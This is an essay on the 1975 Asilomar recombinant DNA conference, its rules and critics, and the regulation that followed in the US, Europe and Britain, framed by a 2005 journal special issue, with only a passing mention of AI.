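# "Recombinant Regulation: The Asilomar Legacy 30 Years On": the 2005 special issue of Science as Culture and its bearing on AI self-governance

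## The 1975 conference and the 2005 special issue

In December 2005 the journal *Science as Culture* published a special issue (volume 14, issue 4) titled "Recombinant Regulation: The Asilomar Legacy 30 Years On". At the Asilomar conference, held in California in February 1975, molecular biologists drew up safety rules for their own research on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different sources and usually then copy inside a living cell. Richard Hindmarsh and Herbert Gottweis edited the issue. Hindmarsh studies the politics of genetic engineering in Australia, the subject of his later book *Edging Towards BioUtopia* (2008). Gottweis was a political scientist whose *Governing Molecules* (1998) compared the American debate over genetic engineering with those in Britain, France and Germany. Both worked in science and technology studies (STS), the field that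 examines how science, technology and society shape one another.

Thirty years on, people still disagreed about whether the conference deserved its reputation. Admirers see it as a successful case of self-governance, in which the developers of a technology write and apply most of the rules for it. They say the biologists noticed a possible danger early, stopped work voluntarily and resumed once they had agreed on precautions. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, calls the meeting's standing "near-mythic" and finds its legacy more in this approach to self-regulation than in any specific rule. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recalls that critics were listing its deficiencies as a model for policymaking long before anyone could properly assess its results. Even Paul Berg, the Stanford biochemist who chaired it, wavered for a time. In a March 1977 television interview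 recounted in the magazine Distillations, he defended the decision to raise the alarm as right "in that time and place" but would not say whether he would do it again.

The argument has outlasted the biological questions because people keep proposing Asilomar as a template for other fields. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, gives climate engineering as an example, and people have since proposed the same template for artificial intelligence.

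### A tumour virus and a gut bacterium

In 1971 Berg planned an experiment, which he later put off, to find out whether a virus could carry a foreign gene into animal cells. Berg's group intended to insert bacterial genes for processing the sugar galactose into SV40, a virus that infects monkeys. They had these genes in a modified form of lambda, a virus that infects bacteria. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in the group, was also interested in putting SV40 DNA into the bacterium *Escherichia coli* to see whether the bacteria would copy it.

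SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and in the laboratory it can make human cells look like tumour cells. Most researchers believed that K-12, the *E. coli* strain used in laboratories, could no longer survive outside laboratory cultures, but Peterson explains that microbiologists feared an altered K-12 might meet the *E. coli* that live in the human gut and create a health hazard. When Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York in June 1971, Robert Pollack, a microbiologist on the staff, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other colleagues. That autumn he told his group to postpone putting the hybrid into *E. coli*, and the postponement became indefinite after a co-worker left in the spring of 1972.

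An outsider to the project raised the objection, and the training of the people involved helps to explain why no insider did. Norton Zinder, a microbiologist at Rockefeller University, recalled in 1975 that most of the early workers on recombinant DNA came from biochemistry or molecular biology. They had little training in microbiology and did not know the usual procedures for avoiding infection. This gap in expertise came up again at the conference.

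Meanwhile splicing became much easier. In 1972 a doctoral student in Herbert Boyer's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, isolated EcoRI, a restriction enzyme (a protein that cuts DNA at particular points). EcoRI leaves "sticky ends", short overhanging strands that pair with those on any other DNA cut by the same enzyme, so a researcher could cut DNA from two unrelated organisms and let the pieces join. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford joined two plasmids this way and put the hybrid into *E. coli*. Plasmids are small rings of DNA that bacteria carry apart from their main chromosome and can often pass to other bacteria. Each of the two made its host resistant to a different antibiotic.

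### Two letters and a moratorium

Boyer reported the result in June 1973 at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, an informal specialist meeting in New Hampshire. That afternoon two researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Dieter Söll of Yale, for a discussion of the hazards. The chairs gave it about half an hour on the last morning. The participants still there voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, and to publish the letter.

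In the letter, which *Science* printed in September 1973, Singer and Söll wrote that researchers could now join DNA from animal viruses to bacterial DNA. They wrote that the hybrids might have "biological activity of unpredictable nature" and might endanger laboratory workers and the public, but also that the experiments could advance knowledge and help relieve human disease. They asked the Academy to set up a committee to study the problem and recommend action or guidelines.

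At Singer's suggestion the Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a handful of colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a single day in April 1974. What they agreed became the Berg letter of July 1974. It appeared in *Science*, *Nature* and the Academy's *Proceedings* over eleven signatures, among them those of Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. The signatories asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

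- Type I: making new plasmids that could spread antibiotic resistance, or the ability to produce toxins, to bacterial strains that lacked it.
- Type II: joining DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses. Berg's postponed experiment belonged here.

They asked colleagues only to "carefully weigh" a further group of experiments, which joined animal DNA to the DNA of plasmids or bacterial viruses. They also asked the NIH director to appoint an advisory committee on hazards and guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

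This moratorium was voluntary and covered only part of the field. It was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. Some researchers went further than the signatories. Roy Curtiss, a bacterial geneticist at the University of Alabama, sent out hundreds of copies of a sixteen-page memorandum in which he promised to stop his Type I work and argued for tighter restrictions. Others resented the letter. Ephraim Anderson, who had handled epidemics of intestinal infection for Britain's public health laboratories, complained to *Nature* about its pompous tone. He was annoyed partly because *Nature* had mistakenly dropped a word when printing the letter, which made it seem to ban work he had been doing for years.

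### Four days in February

The conference ran from Monday 24 to Thursday 27 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. About 140 people took part, though Fredrickson put the number closer to 150. Almost a third came from outside the United States, and Cassata and de Chadarevian count 35 scientists from Europe in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (2025). Berg finalised the invitation list himself. David Baltimore, a virologist and fellow organiser, told the opening session that the participants were there for their expertise or their involvement in the science. A few lawyers spoke, and sixteen journalists attended on condition that they file no stories until the conference ended.

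Three working groups brought draft rules, one on plasmids and bacterial viruses, one on animal viruses, and one on DNA from eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals and plants). The plasmid group, under Richard Novick, had written a long, cautious report that classified experiments in detail. Anderson asked its members to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that can cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted they had too little. Watson, who had signed the Berg letter seven months earlier, now wanted the moratorium lifted without the restrictions the group proposed.

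The animal-virus group took nearly the opposite position. In a single page, most members held that work could go ahead under the existing rules for moderate-risk tumour viruses, except for work with highly pathogenic viruses. One member, Andrew Lewis of the NIH, added a page of dissent. He had made hybrids of SV40 and had declined to share samples unless recipients agreed to precautions. Lewis wanted animal-virus experiments to wait for vectors (the plasmids or viruses that carry foreign DNA into a cell) that were safe at least in theory. By the next day the group had amended its report to endorse both weakened organisms and secure laboratories for work that put viral DNA into bacteria.

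On the Wednesday morning, participants received an open letter objecting to the whole procedure from Science for the People, an organisation of politically radical scientists. The signers, several of them bacterial geneticists and molecular biologists, did not think the profession could regulate the technology wisely on its own. They wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a part in the decisions. The conference did not formally discuss the letter, but a panel of lawyers made a related point that evening. Alexander Capron of the University of Pennsylvania told the scientists that government bodies would insist on a say, and Roger Dworkin of Indiana University explained how they might be liable in court. In Fredrickson's account, the lawyers' predictions made the scientists more determined to unite and show that they could finish what they had begun.

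The organisers wrote a provisional statement overnight. On Thursday morning Sydney Brenner of Cambridge, the only European among them, asked for a show of hands on one sentence: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Nearly everyone raised a hand. The details were more contentious, and one participant shouted that the organisers had "prostituted" his group's work. As the lunch bell rang, Berg called a vote on the whole statement. Cohen protested that he could not support wording he had not seen. Only four or five people voted against it, including Cohen, Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. The vote therefore shows wide agreement that research should resume under some set of precautions, but it is weaker evidence of agreement on the specific precautions, which the participants had first read that morning and were still amending when time ran out.

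### Matching containment to hazard

The organisers' final text appeared in June 1975. Its main idea was containment, both physical and biological. Physical containment meant barriers such as ventilated hoods, restricted access and rooms kept at negative pressure so that air flows in rather than out. Biological containment, which Brenner championed at the conference, meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and vectors that can grow only in those bacteria. The organisers set out four levels of containment, whose stringency was to match the estimated hazard as closely as possible.

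| Level of containment | Estimated hazard |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Researchers can assess the hazard accurately and expect it to be minimal |
| Low | The organism is new, but the evidence suggests that it will not behave differently in the environment, cause notably more disease or resist treatment |
| Moderate | The experiment could well produce an agent with a significant potential to cause disease or upset an ecosystem |
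| High | The organism could cause severe disease or ecological disruption and seriously endanger staff or the public |

The simplest way to copy mouse DNA in *E. coli* at the time was the "shotgun" experiment, in which a researcher cut up the entire genome, inserted the fragments into vectors and let bacteria multiply them, without knowing in advance what any fragment did. The genome of a warm-blooded animal might harbour a dormant virus able to infect people, and one of the bacteria could end up carrying it, so the organisers required a moderate-risk laboratory and a host and vector shown to be unable to flourish outside the laboratory. For frog DNA, they required only a low-risk laboratory and the safest host then available, unless the bacteria made something dangerous. A low-risk laboratory was also enough for a purified mouse gene with a known, harmless function, because the researcher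 would no longer be copying unknown fragments. The organisers ruled out copying DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, copying toxin genes, and large-scale work with recombinant DNA that could make harmful products.

The mouse example also shows how negotiable the levels were. The eukaryote working group had put every shotgun experiment in its highest hazard class, to the dismay of researchers who would have had to compete for scarce high-containment laboratories. A weakened host could make up for some of the missing walls and airlocks, but such hosts were not yet available. A group of lambda specialists designed a safer vector overnight during the conference, but only on paper, so the pause was not quite over for anyone planning a mouse experiment.

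Nobody had good data on the hazards, so the four levels organized precautions around guesses. Fredrickson describes the eukaryote group's assignment of precautions to hazards as arbitrary, and he points out that the experiments that could have shown whether the dangers were real were the same ones that looked dangerous.

### From a statement to a condition of funding

The provisional statement had no legal force, but on 28 February 1975, the day after the conference closed, the new NIH advisory committee adopted it at its first meeting as interim rules for laboratories with federal support. The committee then spent over a year on a fuller version, using the long report by Novick's group as a template. The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976.

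The NIH was the main federal funder of biomedical research, and a university laboratory that ignored its guidelines put its grants at risk. Academic biologists depended heavily on public funds, so this serious threat turned an agreement among colleagues into something closer to an obligation. Asilomar in its American form was thus never pure self-governance, because a government agency enforced the guidelines, even though scientists wrote most of their content.

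In 1976 the NIH could enforce its guidelines only through its grants, so they did not bind a company that paid for its own research. This mattered from the start, because Boyer co-founded Genentech, a firm set up to make drugs with recombinant DNA, that same year. In *Beneath the biotech boom*, the trade publication OODA Loop makes a similar point, that the Asilomar concepts suited academic research and that standards for the biotechnology industry's products came later. By 1991 Fredrickson, who had been director of the NIH when it issued the guidelines, could describe them as governing both public and private use of the technology.

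### The articles of the special issue

The contributors to the special issue take up the story from this point and follow it into industry and into other countries. By title and subject, the contents are:

- Richard Hindmarsh and Herbert Gottweis: the editors' introduction to the Asilomar legacy.
- Sheldon Krimsky, "From Asilomar to Industrial Biotechnology: Risks, Reductionism and Regulation", pages 309–323 according to Tufts University's *Publications* list for him. Krimsky had already written a history of the controversy, *Genetic Alchemy* (1982).
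- Herbert Gottweis, "Transnationalizing Recombinant-DNA Regulation: Between Asilomar, EMBO, the OECD, and the European Community", pages 325–338. The subject is regulation across national borders; EMBO is the European Molecular Biology Organization, a private association of scientists that co-sponsored the conference.
- Gabriele Abels, "The long and winding road way from Asilomar to Brussels" (2005), pages 339–353, on science, politics and the public in European biotechnology regulation.
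- Barbara Prainsack and Ofer Firestine: an article on biotechnology in Israel.
- Richard Hindmarsh: an article on the regulation of genetic engineering in Australia.

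## Krimsky's criticism and the organisers' defence

Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist at Tufts University, had served on the citizens' board that reviewed recombinant DNA research for the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts. He had also sat on the NIH's advisory committee, according to the bookseller Powell's synopsis of *Genetic Alchemy* (1982). By the time he wrote his article for the special issue, he had pursued the three concerns in its title for years: risks, reductionism and regulation.

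### Which risks counted

David Baltimore opened the conference by setting aside two subjects, the genetic engineering of human beings and military use. The first involved values and politics that might obscure the technical discussion. This left biohazard, which covered whether an altered organism might infect people or damage the environment, and how to contain it. Yi (2025) recounts the episode in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, drawing on *Genetic Alchemy*.

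Yi counts *Genetic Alchemy* among the works that fault the participants for an overly technocratic approach to risk. The complaint is about framing, meaning which questions about a technology count as the problem to solve. Framing also determines who counts as an expert. Virologists have special authority on whether a gut bacterium might pick up a tumour virus, but none on who should profit from the technology or bear its dangers. Gottweis made the related argument in *Governing Molecules* that the system of graded risks allowed plenty of technical criticism while keeping molecular biologists in charge.

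The makeup of the meeting affected even the technical rankings. Stanley Falkow, a microbiologist in the plasmid group, recalled that virologists' interests strongly influenced the discussions. Krimsky records his complaint that the strictest prohibitions fell on people who worked with microorganisms.

### Reading risk from genes

Genetic reductionism is the assumption that one can predict an organism's behaviour and risks from its genes, with little regard to its environment. Krimsky took up the subject in a paper for a July 1995 conference in Leuven, Belgium. Tufts University lists the paper as "Risk Assessment of Genetically Engineered Microorganisms: From Genetic Reductionism to Ecological Modeling". That October he and four colleagues published an article on testing genetically engineered microbes in standardised microcosms, small enclosed samples of an ecosystem in which researchers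 can observe a microbe before releasing it.

The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same organism. If a company added one well-understood gene to a harmless soil bacterium, a reductionist would reason that a harmless bacterium plus a harmless gene makes a harmless product. An ecologist would want to know whether the gene helps the bacterium crowd out its neighbours, whether other species acquire the gene, and how these effects vary with the soil and the number of cells released, none of which can be determined from the DNA sequence.

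The Asilomar rules were only partly reductionist. Requiring stricter containment for mouse DNA than for frog DNA was reductionist, but the rules also accounted for the host's chances of surviving outside the laboratory and for possible harm to ecosystems.

Industry put more strain on this scheme. Academic researchers generally grew their bacteria in volumes of less than ten litres, as Scheffler (2025) notes in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of the Boston-area biotechnology industry. A pilot plant needed at least ten times as much and a drug factory thousands of litres, which raised new questions about waste. Farming posed a different problem. A microbe sold to protect crops has to survive outdoors, so the weakened host that made laboratory work safer would make the product useless. In 1988 the OTA, the technology assessment office of the US Congress, published a report devoted to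 planned releases, with options for the criteria agencies should use to review them. In 1992 Krimsky and two colleagues published an analysis of the US Department of Agriculture's environmental assessments for field tests of engineered plants.

### The organisers' case

Twenty years after the conference, two of its organisers, Berg and Singer (1995), argued in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that scientists had acted prudently when they knew little and relaxed the rules as they learned more. Researchers had by then carried out "literally millions of experiments" without incident, and nobody had documented any harm to public health. Most of the experiments were no longer regulated, and good high schools taught some of them. The worry that moving genes between species would upset evolution had largely faded, because biologists had found such exchanges in nature.

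Berg and Singer also credit the scientists' openness with heading off restrictive national legislation, and they recommend the approach for other hazards. They write that regulators sometimes wait for a disaster before they act, and sometimes keep strict rules long after a risk has turned out to be minimal. Guidelines that change with the evidence would avoid both mistakes.

The safety record is strong evidence that the laboratory work was safe, because researchers went on to do the same kinds of experiment with far fewer precautions and the feared epidemics still did not come. If containment had stayed strict, the clean record could have meant either that the organisms were harmless or that the containment worked. The record is much weaker evidence about organisms released into fields, and it is not evidence about who should make the decisions.

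Other critics draw the opposite conclusion from the same record, that the rules were too strict. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, an article marking fifty years since the conference, calls the fears about Frankenstein-type microbes "greatly overstated". Miller and Conko (2011), in *Science Versus Presumption in Assessing Risk*, attack the general idea that over-regulation does little or no harm. Conko worked at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank that has long opposed special rules for biotechnology.

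The rules did disrupt research. Harvard biologists had to borrow bench space at other institutions while they waited for a suitable laboratory, and the Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert took his cloning experiments to Porton Down, the British biological warfare establishment. But the strictest period was short. By late 1978 the NIH had begun to relax its guidelines for DNA from higher organisms, partly because of the discovery of introns, stretches of DNA that interrupt the genes of animals and plants. Cells must edit out introns before they can use the gene. Bacteria apparently couldn't do this, so a stray animal gene was less likely to work inside *E. coli*. Nobody at Asilomar could have known this, so hindsight gives a stronger argument against keeping the rules than against adopting them.

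### The questions left out

Berg and Singer accept that the conference did not consider the ethical and legal implications of genetic engineering. They say the omission was deliberate, partly because time was short and partly because the applications were speculative and "certainly not imminent".

A narrow agenda also made it easier to agree, as the fate of a statement on biological weapons shows. Cobb (2025) traces it in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*. The plasmid group wanted the final declaration to call for an international treaty against building altered microorganisms for any military purpose. Baltimore ruled the subject out, even while calling recombinant DNA possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare. The organisers then left the group's statement out of their draft. When participants asked why, Baltimore called it "a conscious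 decision" and explained that the meeting had split, with some people regarding the matter as one of free inquiry. Berg's compromise was a sentence to the effect that some experiments should not go ahead with the containment then available. If one sentence caused this much trouble, a full debate on weapons, eugenics and patents could easily have left the conference with no agreed statement.

The guest list had a similar effect. Cobb writes that Berg invited Niels Jerne, the Danish immunologist who chaired EMBO's council, to join the organising committee. Jerne took no part and later excused himself, citing influenza. A colleague remembered him saying he thought "the whole damn thing was wrong". Cobb suggests that Jerne's presence might have strengthened the opponents of any declaration.

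The absence of Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist, probably hurt the meeting more. Meselson had isolated the first restriction enzyme and had helped bring about President Nixon's 1969 decision to give up biological weapons. Cobb finds no sign that anyone considered inviting him. After the conference, Baltimore said that a treaty on biological warfare would be a good idea, and an official from the US arms control agency phoned to tell him that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already covered new weapons. Meselson could presumably have told the organisers this at the conference in February.

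It is less clear that a discussion of weapons would have changed anything. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after Asilomar, and in 1980 its members confirmed that it applied to recombinant DNA. The Soviet Union signed it, but had begun a secret programme to build weapons with recombinant DNA before the conference met. A declaration by 140 biologists would probably not have stopped a government that was prepared to break a treaty.

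The radical scientists of Science for the People were missing too. Ethan Signer, Baltimore's colleague at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), belonged to the organisation's Genetics and Society Group, founded in December 1974. Yi recounts that when the head of the eukaryote working group asked him about hazards, Signer proposed discussing eugenics and who controlled the direction of research. He was not invited to the conference. Another member, Jonathan King, told an interviewer that attending would have been "a set-up", with one left-winger among 150 people. Brenner regretted the group's absence and said that most participants read its open letter and threw it away. One of the non-scientists who attended recalled in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) that there were only four of them, and that his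 task was to warn the scientists how severely society would punish an accident.

Science for the People's questions did not depend on how soon the technology would arrive. In its magazine article *Dealing With Experts*, the group asked who decides when human variability becomes a genetic "defect", and warned that genetic remedies might replace social ones. The subject was not new in 1975 either. At a summer school in Sicily in 1971, about eighty people argued until midnight over the ethics of Berg's planned experiments, though Berg would have preferred to discuss health hazards. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a study of the German and American debates, reports that by May 1973 the magazine *Medical World News* was already defending "human genetic engineering" against its dystopian reputation.

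Berg and Singer are nevertheless right that inherited changes to human DNA were a long way off, and a four-day meeting could reasonably leave them to others. They praise the later Human Genome Project for funding work on its ethical and social implications. Their defence is weakest on commerce, because that was already under way.

### Patents and the race for insulin

Stanford applied for a patent on the basic methods of recombinant DNA in November 1974, three months before the conference. Stanley Cohen had filed an invention disclosure with the university on 24 June, about a month before the publication of the Berg letter, which he and Herbert Boyer signed. The work behind the patent included a 1973 experiment in which they and Berg's student John Morrow copied frog DNA in bacteria. In May 1974 the *New York Times* had reported that such methods could turn bacteria into insulin factories.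 Morrow refused to waive his claim as a co-inventor and asked how anyone could patent work that the NIH had largely paid for.

Berg knew about the patent application as he prepared for Asilomar. Yi cites an earlier book by Cobb for the view that Berg feared publicity about it would derail the safety talks. During the meeting Robert Helling, another co-author, asked Cohen about the application, and Cohen refused to discuss it. The organisers therefore knew that commercial applications were not remote, even if few of the other participants knew about the patent. On this point the evidence supports Krimsky's argument that a discussion confined to biohazard left out interests that were already shaping the field.

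Cohen later presented the patent as a safety measure. At a symposium in June 1976 he said Stanford intended to make industrial licensees follow the NIH guidelines. But the race to clone the insulin gene soon showed how weak the guidelines could be, even in a university. In January 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, began copying the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The laboratory learned of the breach on 4 February but kept working with the clones and destroyed them only later. An observer in Boyer's laboratory reported that among its young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

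Cloning the natural human gene required a laboratory of the highest containment level, P4. Genentech legally avoided this requirement when Boyer hired chemists at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles to build the gene from scratch. The guidelines were aimed at unknown fragments of animal and viral DNA, so they did not block the use of a synthetic gene with a known sequence, and in September 1978 the team produced insulin in bacteria. Yi presents this as an escape from regulation, and it did give Genentech an advantage. But although the guidelines did not bind Genentech, they led it to a safer method, since a gene built in the laboratory could not carry a hidden tumour virus, the hazard that had worried the conference.

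### Cambridge makes its own rules

In February 1976 Harvard placed a small notice in a local newspaper announcing a public meeting about plans to "renovate" laboratory space. The notice did not mention recombinant DNA. Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory, one level below the strictest, and several of its biologists opposed it. In June a *Boston Phoenix* story headed "Biohazards at Harvard" reached the mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, who had long picked fights with the university and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking.

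That spring, the MIT chapter of Science for the People had surveyed 150 technicians, students and others, and drawn attention to poor safety training and the lack of clean places to eat. The group also warned that the new laboratory's exhaust would blow towards a daycare centre. Vellucci held hearings, where he asked why anyone would put such a laboratory in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. Scheffler argues that the campaign turned recombinant DNA from a question of national research policy into one of public health. This gave the city power over the research, because American towns had long had broad authority to ban threats to residents' health.

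The city council halted P3 and P4 work for three months and set up the Cambridge Experimental Review Board. Its members included clerical workers, physicians, a former mayor and Krimsky. In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the research with more safeguards than the NIH required, including health monitoring for laboratory workers. The council's ordinance also banned P4 work and created a committee to oversee the universities. Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that the city now forbade work the NIH allowed.

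Krimsky's own board complicates the case against Asilomar. It wrote that decisions about risks and benefits should not be left to "the inner circles of the scientific establishment", and its members showed that laypeople could master a technical dispute. Yet they too declined to take up the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering, which they considered beyond their remit. Changing who decided brought closer attention to workers and neighbours but did not bring in the ethical questions that the conference had left out.

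### Companies that wanted rules

Congress never passed a law extending the NIH guidelines to privately funded firms. In California, companies tended to look for lenient towns. Genentech settled in South San Francisco partly because its managers feared further demands for regulation elsewhere, and its rival Cetus put its laboratories outside Berkeley. Critics of self-governance would expect this outcome.

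In the Boston area, by contrast, Biogen, founded by an international group of scientists including Gilbert, chose Cambridge in 1980 although it knew the local rules were stricter. It wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and according to an internal document, "the battle […] has been fought" in Cambridge, while the surrounding towns remained uncertain. The city had accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978, and Biogen helped to revive it. At the hearings, Krimsky warned that no federal rules restrained private companies and proposed that they pay for independent monitoring of their waste water. Biogen accepted inspections, fees and health monitoring, but resisted a full annual permit review, which might have led to the closure of an expensive plant at any time. The council passed the new ordinance in April 1981 by eight votes to one, with Vellucci against.

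The Genetics Institute, another new firm, learned the same lesson. It first tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules, and 200 worried residents came to a meeting about the plan. A local politician asked how people in Somerville should feel if the technology had frightened scientists five years earlier. The company gave up the site, met more opposition in Boston and moved to Cambridge in 1982.

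Banks also came to value the rules. A laboratory cost up to four times as much as an office and was hard to convert to other uses, so lenders wanted proof that the neighbours could not shut it down. By the 1990s the industry's state association was offering towns a model ordinance based on Cambridge's, and by 2024 about ninety communities in the area had rules of their own.

In *Genetic Alchemy* Krimsky concluded that the national trend soon overtook the local debates. Scheffler's evidence counts against this, and against the common assumption that companies always want the lightest rules. It also shows how far an Asilomar-style system could reach into industry once a city gave the NIH guidelines legal force. But this was no longer self-governance, since elected councils wrote and enforced the rules. The later ordinances didn't necessarily give residents more say, either. The industry's model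 ordinance left approval to a town's board of health instead of a public hearing, on terms that suited the companies.

### Products and processes

The federal government took a separate route in 1984, when the White House science office proposed a Coordinated Framework for biotechnology, which it revised in 1986 (Fogleman, 1987, *Regulating Science*). The framework covered commercial products because it relied mainly on existing laws and on agencies that already dealt with foods, drugs, plants and pesticides. According to the National Academies' *Governmental Regulation of Biotechnology*, the government wanted both to protect health and the environment from risks that were still conjectural and to see the industry prosper.

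The framework favoured product-based regulation, in which the traits of the finished organism trigger the rules, over process-based regulation, in which the use of genetic engineering triggers them. For example, if two crops tolerate the same weedkiller, one through conventional breeding and the other through an inserted gene, a product-based system treats them alike, while a process-based system applies its rules only to the engineered crop.

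American practice did not always match the principle. Berg and Singer complained in 1995 that engineered plants with precise, known changes faced stricter requirements than conventionally bred plants with unknown ones, and called this "scientifically indefensible". They partly blamed the debate that scientists had started in the 1970s, because it had focused on the novelty of the technique. Kershen, Miller and Parrott make the same complaint about later crops in *A Risk-Based Approach to the Regulation of Genetically Engineered Organisms*.

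*Regulating Genetic Engineering*, in Issues in Science and Technology, replies that companies describe genetic engineering as ordinary when they argue against regulation and as radical when they want patents. This is a fair criticism of the rhetoric, but a method can be both new enough to patent and safe. The article also argues that scientific estimates of risk cannot by themselves determine how much risk a society should accept, and this argument is harder to answer.

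One can share Krimsky's interest in ecology without supporting process-based rules. Whether a weedkiller-tolerant crop causes trouble depends on such things as whether wild relatives grow nearby and can cross with it, regardless of how the breeder produced it. In their comparison, however, Berg and Singer treat precise knowledge of a plant's genes as a guide to its safety, an inference that an ecological assessment calls into question. Such an assessment would examine the conventional crop as closely as the engineered one.

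## How the Asilomar approach fared in Europe, Australia and Israel

American biologists could settle most matters with one funding agency, but in Western Europe every country had its own research councils, ministries and laws. Gottweis's article in the special issue follows regulation through three organisations that worked across borders: EMBO, the European Community and the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, in which mostly wealthy countries coordinate policy). Cassata and de Chadarevian cite the article to show that the NIH and EMBO worked together to relax the guidelines in the 1970s, but that the Community's growing role in regulation led to conflicts with the United States in the 1980s. Their own research, based on minutes, letters and interviews, explains how EMBO gained its influence and why it later lost it.

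### EMBO's committee and the American guidelines

EMBO was a self-selecting club of leading scientists, but it depended on public money from an intergovernmental body, the European Molecular Biology Conference. The Berg letter alarmed many of its scientists. Charles Weissmann, a Zürich molecular biologist on EMBO's council, reported a suspicion that the Americans were setting up a "closed shop", where they would keep exploring their first results while a moratorium kept everyone else out.

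In July 1975 EMBO's delegates to Asilomar proposed a standing committee on recombinant DNA. The governments agreed, but Britain wanted the committee confined to technical matters. National governments would keep control of regulation, and the European Science Foundation, an association of research councils and academies, would study ethics and social responsibility, which Asilomar had left out.

The committee first met in February 1976, at Heathrow Airport. It recommended that Western European countries other than Britain adopt the forthcoming NIH guidelines, which it regarded as "the upper limit of stringency necessary". A few days later Weissmann wrote to the NIH that the evidence did not justify any further tightening. The NIH's advisers had already worked out the containment levels in December, so the journalist Nicholas Wade overstated EMBO's influence when he described it as a kind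 of "veto power". But American biologists did have to worry about rivals working under easier rules.

These worries mattered more once the NIH began to revise its guidelines. In November 1977 EMBO's committee called for much less containment, especially for work with *E. coli* K-12. Within weeks France drafted similar rules and approved an experiment with DNA from adenovirus, a common human virus, in a P3 laboratory, while the American rules still required P4 for such work. In December John Tooze, EMBO's executive secretary, argued the European case at an NIH hearing, and the *New York Times* reported that Europeans were already doing studies the United States barred.

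In January 1978 virologists from both sides of the Atlantic met at Ascot, near London. They concluded that copying viral DNA in bacteria was no riskier than working with the virus itself, and usually less risky. The NIH adopted most of their recommendations that December. EMBO's committee then endorsed the new American rules for Europe and argued that stricter national rules would put European biologists "at a disadvantage".

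Each side could therefore cite the other as a reason to loosen its rules. Such competition encourages looser rules whatever the hazards, so the loosening by itself does not show that the work was safe. EMBO did pay for better evidence. Its researchers joined DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, to plasmids and bacterial viruses, and tested whether the hybrids could infect mouse cells. The signatories of the Berg letter had worried about this type of hybrid. None of the hybrids was as infective as polyoma DNA alone, and most were much less so. But the results appeared in 1979, after the NIH had relaxed its rules, so they probably confirmed the decision more than they caused it.

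The quick change left Europe with an expensive building that it only partly needed. The new European Molecular Biology Laboratory in Heidelberg finished a containment hut in November 1977, at a planned cost of about five million German marks. Three years later, nobody had asked to do P4 work there, although its less secure laboratories were crowded.

### Britain's route through workplace safety

Huzair (2020), in *Risk and regulatory culture*, argues that British discussion of regulation began independently of the American debate, with the appointment in 1970 of a committee on safety at work under Lord Robens, a trade unionist and Labour politician. The committee dealt with workplaces in general, where about 1,000 people a year were dying, and had no brief on recombinant DNA. Its report led to the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which covered universities as well as factories. In March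 1973, before the Act passed, a technician at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine caught smallpox, and two visitors to her hospital ward died of it.

Huzair's case is therefore stronger on the concerns that shaped British policy than on its timing. Britain set up its first working party on genetic manipulation, under Lord Ashby, in July 1974, the month of the Berg letter. But the working party reported in January 1975, before Asilomar, and by then British officials had good reason to think first of laboratory staff. They worried less about an epidemic among the general public, the fear that dominated the American debate.

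This emphasis gave trade unions seats on the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, which first met in December 1976. The group had eight scientific and medical experts, four union members, four people representing the public interest, two from industry and one from the heads of universities. It reviewed proposals case by case. Unlike the NIH, it operated under a safety law that also covered companies.

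Despite its mixed membership, the group kept to technical questions. Mark Richmond told a parliamentary committee in 1978 that the group had agreed early on not to address "the social ramifications of the science". Its members were subject to the Official Secrets Act until July 1978. At a conference in 1979, Robert Pritchard, a British professor, complained that the group reached decisions "with all the openness of a papal enclave".

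Britain also could not stay stricter than its competitors for long. In 1978 the group proposed a new method of assessing risk that Sydney Brenner had devised, and hoped that Europe would prefer it to the NIH's rules. British industry and EMBO rejected it. By March 1979 the group's criteria were very close to the American ones. In 1984 a successor without public-interest members replaced the group.

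### The OECD's finding and the European directives

The OECD reached the conclusion most molecular biologists had wanted. In its *Recommendation of the Council* (1986), member countries recognised that there was "no scientific basis for specific legislation" on recombinant DNA organisms. A group of national experts set out the argument in a report known as the Blue Book. The experts argued that any risks from these organisms would be of the same kind as those from conventional ones, so regulators could assess both in much the same way. They added that the results could be easier to predict than those of older methods, because researchers who splice DNA often know which gene they are moving. If the technique added no special hazard, existing laws on food, medicines and pollution would be enough.

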